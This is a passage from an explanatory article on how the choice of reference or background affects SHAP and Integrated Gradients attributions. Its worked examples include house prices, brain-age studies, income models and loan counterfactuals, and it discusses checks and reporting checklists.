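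The two figures for the training data, 172 and 260 dollars, are the most worrying because an analyst could reasonably describe both references as "the average over the data". The ranking of features also changed. The building's quality grade was especially important with the 100 sampled homes, while size got more weight with the cluster centres. Chance may explain part of the difference, since 100 homes can be an unrepresentative sample, a problem Merrick and Taly found with bicycle rentals.

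Comparable homes gave almost the same mean effect per square foot as random ones, which suggests that similarity matters little for this average. Xu and colleagues also report no significant differences between the distributions, but their p-values for random homes against more similar ones are below 0.001. Similarity mattered more for the direction of the scores. The study checked whether extra space and a better grade raised the price, and whether traffic noise lowered it. Comparisons with single homes met these expectations more often than other methods, and for several features the agreement generally improved as the two homes became more alike. This is encouraging, but an explanation that matches expectations is not necessarily faithful to the model, which may have learned something odd.

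Comparing a home with only one other also has weaknesses. The 27,000 dollars for 430 square feet is 63 dollars per square foot, a third of the average, so one comparison is a poor guide to the value of space in general. A different comparable home could give a different answer, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual home may have no good match. The model's error of 10.6% is about 64,000 dollars for a home worth 600,000, more than twice the score for size, although errors for two similar homes may partly cancel. The researchers call their explanations more intuitive but did not test them on buyers or sellers.

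*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) also uses similar cases as references. It explains each unusual reading using SHAP, with background records that resemble that reading. This avoids comparisons with irrelevant records. But if the chosen records are unusual in the same way, the comparison will hide what made the reading unusual.

### Weather and brain scans

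Other recent applications state a reference but do not try a second one. Among tools for explaining weather and climate models, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) runs Integrated Gradients from the long-term average of each weather variable, while *GeoXplain* (2026) starts from a smoothed copy of the current weather and leaves other references to future work. A heatwave over half a continent differs from the long-term average across the whole area, so all of it can receive a score under the first reference. Smoothing would leave most of the heatwave in place, so the second reference would highlight sharper features, such as the edge of the hot air.

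Studies of brain ageing also use different references. Scheffel and Sihag (2026), in *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap*, trained a network on scans of 934 healthy people to estimate age from the thickness of the cortex in 68 regions. They applied it to 464 people with mild cognitive impairment who had repeated scans. The gap between predicted and actual age grew 0.375 years per year faster in people with deposits of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. They divided this difference among the inputs with Integrated Gradients, using the average healthy scan as the reference.

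The total of 0.375 does not depend on the reference, because changing the reference adds the same constant to every scan's total score, which does not affect how fast the gap grows. In a linear network, each region's share would not depend on the reference either, because the term wᵢx̃ᵢ is the same for every scan and cancels. In a nonlinear network like this one, the shares can depend on the reference, as Scheffel and Sihag acknowledge.

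No single region accounted for more than 7.7% of the difference. When the difference was divided among patterns of thickness across the whole cortex instead, one pattern accounted for 83.2%. The reference was the same in both cases, so this large change came from the choice of features. The 83.2% figure was tested thoroughly in other ways. Retraining the network ten times gave shares between 78.8% and 83.5%, and leaving out a correction for differences between scanners gave 87.5%. But every test used the average healthy scan as the reference, so the effect of changing it is unknown.

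*Brain-PACE* (2026) uses each person's own earlier scan as the reference. Its network estimates the time between two scans, and Integrated Gradients starts from the earlier one, so any part of the brain that has not changed gets a score of zero. If someone has always had a thin cortex in one region, that region could get a large score against the average healthy scan but zero against their own earlier scan. The right reference depends on whether a doctor wants to know how a patient differs from healthy people or what has changed since the last visit.

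## How should a reference be chosen, and what can be checked?

A doctor can compare a patient's scan with those of healthy people or with the patient's own scan from last year. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the model gives no reason to prefer one. Some researchers therefore let the person who wants the explanation choose the reference. Others look for a single reference that would suit every case.

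### Starting from the question

Letzgus and colleagues leave the reference value to the user. The best argument for this is that only the user knows what the explanation is for. An owner who wants to contest a valuation needs a different comparison from an engineer looking for faults in the model. However, a price alone does not identify a particular house, and a user who has never seen the model's other predictions may not know which price to choose.

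In Merrick and Taly's "formulate, approximate, explain" procedure, the user chooses a group of cases as the reference instead of a number. The user does this by asking a contrastive question, such as "why 320,000 dollars rather than the predicted prices of other houses in this street?" The houses in the street then form the background distribution. The analyst draws references from it, approximates the Shapley values against each one, and summarises the results. The reference values are the model's predictions for these references.

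A medical example shows how much the reference group matters. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a network on 79 features from a health survey to predict whether people would die within 15 years. For one 67-year-old man, age and sex accounted for most of his high predicted risk when he was compared with the general population, but neither mattered when he was compared with men over 60. Chen and colleagues consider the second comparison closer to the one a doctor would make. It shows only that his age and sex do not set him apart from other men over 60. His predicted risk is the same in both comparisons, so the second does not support their suggestion that he may have no cause for concern.

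*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) divides the question into three parts: which outcomes to compare with, which features to hold fixed, and how the other features may vary. If an owner asks why a house is not worth more than 350,000 dollars, given its street, the references are more expensive houses on the same street, so the street itself scores zero. Watson proposes choosing the references that are most useful for the person's decision. People may want to check a model for bias, validate its performance, learn how the world works or find out what to change, and each purpose can call for a different comparison.

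### Can a reference be neutral?

If every house had the same neutral reference, two owners could compare their scores, and no estate agent could pick a flattering reference. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, points out that "neutral" is ambiguous, because an input can be uninformative to people, to the data or to the model. For example, a black image is uninformative to people, but a classifier that separates black images from white ones would label it "black" with high confidence.

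Tan therefore defines neutrality by the model's output. The baseline is the input that gives the classifier's probabilities the highest entropy, meaning that they are spread as evenly as possible over the classes. Tan tested this on small artificial tables in which only some features determined the label. Integrated Gradients came closest to the correct explanation when the baseline was near the input with the highest entropy. The correct explanation is unknown for images of handwritten digits, so Tan used a combination of several methods' explanations instead. This evidence is weaker because the methods may share errors.

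An ordinary regression model outputs a single number, so it has no probabilities to even out. The closest equivalent is probably the mean of the target, which is the best guess under squared error for someone who knows nothing about the case. Even if everyone accepted the mean as neutral, it would be only a reference value, which many different houses share.

The guidelines by Morasso and colleagues also need adapting for regression. They recommend a baseline that lies on the decision boundary, within the data, and as close as possible to the explained case. Closeness is meant to keep the path of Integrated Gradients from crossing the boundary several times, which distorted the scores in their experiments. In regression, a reference value chosen by the user would have to replace the boundary. The baseline can easily still be required to lie within the data, but requiring it to be close brings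 back the problems of the nearest root point, whose position depends on the units and which favours positive scores.

### Cases with the outcome the user wants

Someone whose loan application failed usually wants to know what would have to be different for it to succeed. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a background of all accepted applicants is unsuitable for this, because many of those applicants have little in common with the rejected applicant. An applicant with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with home-owners who have had accounts for decades. The paper instead uses counterfactual cases, which resemble the applicant but received the other decision. In its experiments, these were the applicant's 100 nearest neighbours.

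They also report whether each feature is above or below its average in the references, because a Shapley value does not show which way to change a feature. In the curved model from earlier, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², the prediction is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, and both cases score −1 against the reference x = 1. To reach the reference's higher prediction of 2, a person at x = 0 needs to raise x, while a person at x = 2 needs to lower it.

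On three public datasets, these explanations were better than those with other backgrounds at indicating how to reverse a decision. However, Albini and colleagues designed the measure of success themselves, with this use in mind, and tested only yes/no classifiers built from decision trees. The idea transfers to regression if the user names a target. For a target of 350,000 dollars, a suitable reference for the owner's house is a 135 m² house with a garden, and the area then scores −30,000. This score belongs to the whole difference of 15 m², so it does not mean that one more square metre would add 30,000 dollars, a misreading that Sarpong and Commey list among those that occur in published work. Even the figure of 2,000 dollars per square metre describes the model, not the effect of an extension on the selling price.

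When few real cases have the target value, software can generate some. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that takes the training cases with predictions closest to the target, perturbs them slightly, and searches from each for inputs whose prediction is about equal to the target. The paper applies this to a random forest that predicts house prices for blocks in California, using the lowest price in the training data as the target. Nearly all the scores in the resulting explanation were positive. The explanations that used 100 random blocks, 100 cluster centres or all 16,512 training blocks as the background looked very similar to each other and quite different from this one.

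The positive scores result from the choice of target, since almost every block is worth more than the cheapest one and most of its features help explain why. Geada and colleagues recommend such references for people without technical training, because everyone understands a comparison with the cheapest houses. But the explanation cannot show why a block is priced below ordinary ones, which may be what its residents want to know.

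### A reference fitted to the model

Another proposal is to choose the reference by optimisation. Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, wanted a single reference point a that could explain how features contribute at every level of the output, from the lowest predictions to the highest. For the cases at each level, they average the product of a feature's slope and its distance from a, then add corrections for curvature and interactions. If the approximation works, f(a) plus these contributions equals the output at that level. They search for the a that makes these sums best match the actual outputs at 99 levels.

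Merz and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts what proportion of bicycle rentals in Washington come from casual users. One reference point matched the outputs well at all levels, so analysts could use it to compare the role of temperature in low and high predictions. But when the researchers trained four networks for the same task, each had a different best reference point. They also acknowledge that separate references for, say, the top few per cent of predictions might give a more "honest" description, but would make explanations harder to compare across levels.

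The criterion measures how well an approximation works, not whether the reference it selects gives a comparison anyone would ask about. In a linear model the approximation is exact for every reference value a, so the optimisation gives no reason to choose the average house over the neighbour's or over a house of minus 20 m². The criterion is useful for summarising a nonlinear model across its whole range, but an owner who asks about one house still has to name a comparison.

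Of these proposals, the group of cases named in a question fits regression best. It provides complete reference inputs for the method and a recognisable comparison for the user. Counterfactual cases are one such group, suited to people who want a different outcome. A neutral or fitted reference is more useful to a developer who needs to compare thousands of explanations.

### What an average hides

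Each reference in a group produces its own explanation, and software usually reports only the average. Chen and colleagues, like Merrick and Taly, prove that Shapley values computed against a background distribution equal the average of those computed against each of its members. This holds when the method fills in absent features from the references without adjusting for the features that are present.

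Suppose the background for the owner's house consists of the neighbour's house, with a predicted price of 310,000 dollars, and a house of 90 m² with a garden, with one of 260,000. In thousands of dollars, the scores are:

| Compared with | Reference value | Area | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's house | 310 | −20 | +30 |
| The smaller house | 260 | +60 | 0 |
| Average of both | 285 | +20 | +15 |

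The area lowers the price compared with the neighbour's house and raises it compared with the smaller one, and the garden adds either 30 or nothing. Averaging these comparisons gives a moderate increase for the area and half the usual amount for the garden, and neither result is true in either comparison.

Merrick and Taly found a real example in a model that estimates the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gave a well-educated person a probability of only 0.06. The average score for education was −0.01, so education seemed irrelevant. They then computed the scores against each reference separately and grouped references that gave similar scores.

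| References | Share of references | Mean prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Group A | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Group B | 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Group C | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Group D | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Group E | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | +0.01 |

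Education counted in this person's favor when they were compared with group B, and heavily against them when they were compared with group E. Group A contained more than half of the references. Their predictions were as low as the person's own, and comparing the person with them explained almost nothing. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the scores before relying on their mean, and reporting groups like these when the mean hides too much.

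Averaging over references can also make a feature look unimportant because most of them have the same value for it as the case being explained. In another of their examples, a removal company's model recommends only men who are good lifters. In the data, 90% of applicants are men, and 50% are good lifters, all of whom are men. For a man who lifts well, the average scores are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, although the model requires both. An auditor could conclude that sex hardly matters. If the reference were a woman who lifts well, being male would score 1 and lifting 0. The data contain no such woman, so the average leaves out the comparison that best exposes the discrimination.

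### The luck of the sample

Analysts often use about 100 background cases to save computing time, but choosing a different 100 can change the explanation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this on four datasets by explaining the same predictions of the same models with five different background samples. In the most unstable case they describe in detail, a neural network trained on credit data, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. For the same type of network on two smaller datasets, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96 to 97% of runs.

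The sizes of the scores changed much less than their order. When several features have similar scores, small changes are enough to reorder them, so the top three features may differ even when the scores, read as amounts of money, barely change. In regression, however, the amounts can also be very uncertain, as they were for the hour feature in Merrick and Taly's bicycle model.

Hwang and colleagues studied only classifiers, and their software did not fully control the random sampling of feature combinations in SHAP. Some of the variation may therefore come from that sampling rather than from the background. Explanations could also be unstable when predictions were confident.

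Replacing the sample with cluster centres made the explanations much more stable, but often moved them away from the explanations based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit data, 89% of the explanations with cluster centres differed substantially from the full-data version in their top three features, compared with 6% for random samples. Geada and colleagues found no such gap in their housing example, so the effect depends on the data and the model. Hwang and colleagues note that cluster centres define a different background, so the explanations answer a different question. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the shift, because the results hardly change from run to run.

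Sampling error is easy to report. If s is the standard deviation of a feature's scores against N randomly drawn references, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean score ± 1.96 · s / √N

Using the whole test set as references instead of 100 cases narrowed the interval for the hour in the bicycle model to between 0.0 and 5.1, a tenth of its former width. Narrowing an interval that much takes about 100 times as many references. A narrow interval only shows that the average is precise, and the scores being averaged can still have opposite signs.

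### Checks that need no correct answer

The simplest check is to add up the scores and compare the total with f(x) − ỹ. Suppose the owner asked for a comparison with the neighbour's house, which should give a total of 10,000 dollars. If the scores add up to 55,000 instead, the software has probably used the average house. With a background distribution, ỹ is the average of the predictions for the references, so an analyst should report that number too. The check also catches calculation errors, such as those caused by using too few steps in Integrated Gradients. It cannot distinguish between two reference houses with the same predicted price.

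When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output with the same features. The analyst then compares their references and how they treat absent features, and estimates each method's approximation error. The disagreement is evidence about the methods themselves only if all of this matches. Sarpong and Commey also recommend replacing the model's trained weights with random ones. Scores that barely change after this cannot describe what the model has learned.

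References should also be realistic. In the income example, Merrick and Taly tried references whose features were drawn evenly from all possible values. Almost every reference then had capital gains, although more than 90% of people in the data had none. As a result, capital gains received a score of −0.79, which obscured the contributions of the other features. Unrealistic inputs also make deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but show no bias on the artificial mixtures that SHAP evaluates. Using real cases as references reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because SHAP still mixes their features with those of the case being explained.

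A reference can be realistic without appearing in the data. A woman who is a good lifter is a realistic applicant, even though the removal company's records contain none.

Removal tests replace the features with the highest scores and measure how far the prediction moves. The result depends on what the tester puts in place of the removed values, so these tests are not an independent check on explanations. Tan notes that one early study replaced each pixel with its opposite and another used random numbers. Each replacement is a reference, and an explanation computed against the same reference has an advantage, as the particle collision experiment showed. A removal test can therefore indicate whether scores fit a given comparison, but not whether the user chose the right comparison.

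### Reporting the choice

Sarpong and Commey published a checklist in July 2026 for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a proposal, and it is not an agreed standard. Its ten items are short to fill in for a simple case, such as the owner's house against the neighbour's (amounts in thousands of dollars):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Linear model, predicted price |
| Features and display | Area in m², garden as 0 or 1, signed scores |
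| Reference | The neighbour's house: 130 m², no garden, predicted price 310 |
| Meaning of an absent feature | It takes the neighbour's value |
| Path or sampling | Both orders of switching the two features |
| Mathematical guarantees | Scores add up to 10, and unused features score zero |
| Approximation and uncertainty | Exact calculation |
| Randomisation check | Random weights give different scores |
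| Faithfulness and stability | Adding only a garden to the neighbour's house raises its price by 30; a reference 1 m² larger lowers the area's score by 2 |
| Known weaknesses | The model's typical error of 25 exceeds the difference of 10 |

The item on the reference covers which reference the researchers used and, if it was a distribution, how many samples they drew. It does not cover why they chose that reference or what result another reasonable one would have given. Both would be worth adding, because an odd reference can mislead readers even when it is described precisely.

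### Convenient references

If people are free to choose the reference, they can pick one that supports the result they want. An estate agent who wants to praise the size of the owner's house can compare it with the cheapest house in town, and a buyer who wants a discount can compare it with the most expensive. The table adds two such houses to the earlier comparisons, in thousands of dollars.

| Compared with | Reference value | Area | Garden |
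|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest house (40 m², no garden) | 130 | +160 | +30 |
| Average house | 265 | +40 | +15 |
| The neighbour's house | 310 | −20 | +30 |
| Most expensive house (200 m², garden) | 480 | −160 | 0 |

A reference can also hide a feature's effect. An insurer who compares an older customer only with people of the same age will find that age contributes nothing to the premium. Chen and colleagues had a good reason to do the same when they compared the 67-year-old with men over 60. Hwang and colleagues cite *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, by Laberge and colleagues, as evidence that the make-up of the background affects the scores.

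Sarpong and Commey reply that dependence on the reference is a fault only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. Otherwise, scores computed with different references answer different questions. Watson likewise holds that some explanations suit a person's purpose better than others and that one can argue about which, so giving up on a single ideal explanation does not mean "anything goes".

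Stating the reference lets readers see why age scored zero, and showing several lets them see which conclusions depend on the choice. In the table, the area's score changes sign between references, so "the size makes this house expensive" is true only in some comparisons, while the garden doesn't lower the price in any of them.

This reply is weaker when the interested party selects all the references. The agent, for example, could present three small houses as a range. It helps if the analyst fixes the references before seeing any scores, as the order of Merrick and Taly's steps implies, and if the person affected by the prediction can add a reference of their own.

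### Do chosen references help users?

There is little evidence that they do. Sarpong and Commey write that most evaluations of attributions involve only the model, and that tests with experts doing real tasks "remain rare". Such tests are expensive and often too small to detect an effect, but automatic tests are a poor substitute. In a text benchmark that Sarpong and Commey describe, methods that did well on automatic measures often failed to find the words that people had marked as evidence.

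Several recommendations about users are plausible but untested. Geada and colleagues recommend the cheapest houses as a reference for non-technical readers, but avoided user studies because these tend to measure whether an explanation sounds plausible. That is a good reason not to let users judge whether scores are correct, but finding out whether people understand a comparison requires testing it with them. The 2025 study of house prices near Seattle, which compared pairs of homes, also did not test its explanations on buyers or sellers.

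Merrick and Taly base their procedure on psychological research suggesting that people explain surprising events by contrasting them with normal ones. The experiment with everyday scenes found that listeners often agree on which alternative a questioner has in mind. These findings support contrastive explanations in general, but they do not show that an owner who sees −20,000 and +30,000 compared with the neighbour's house makes a better decision than one who sees +40,000 and +15,000 compared with the average. Showing several references could also confuse people, and Hwang and colleagues leave open how to present variation between explanations to non-experts.
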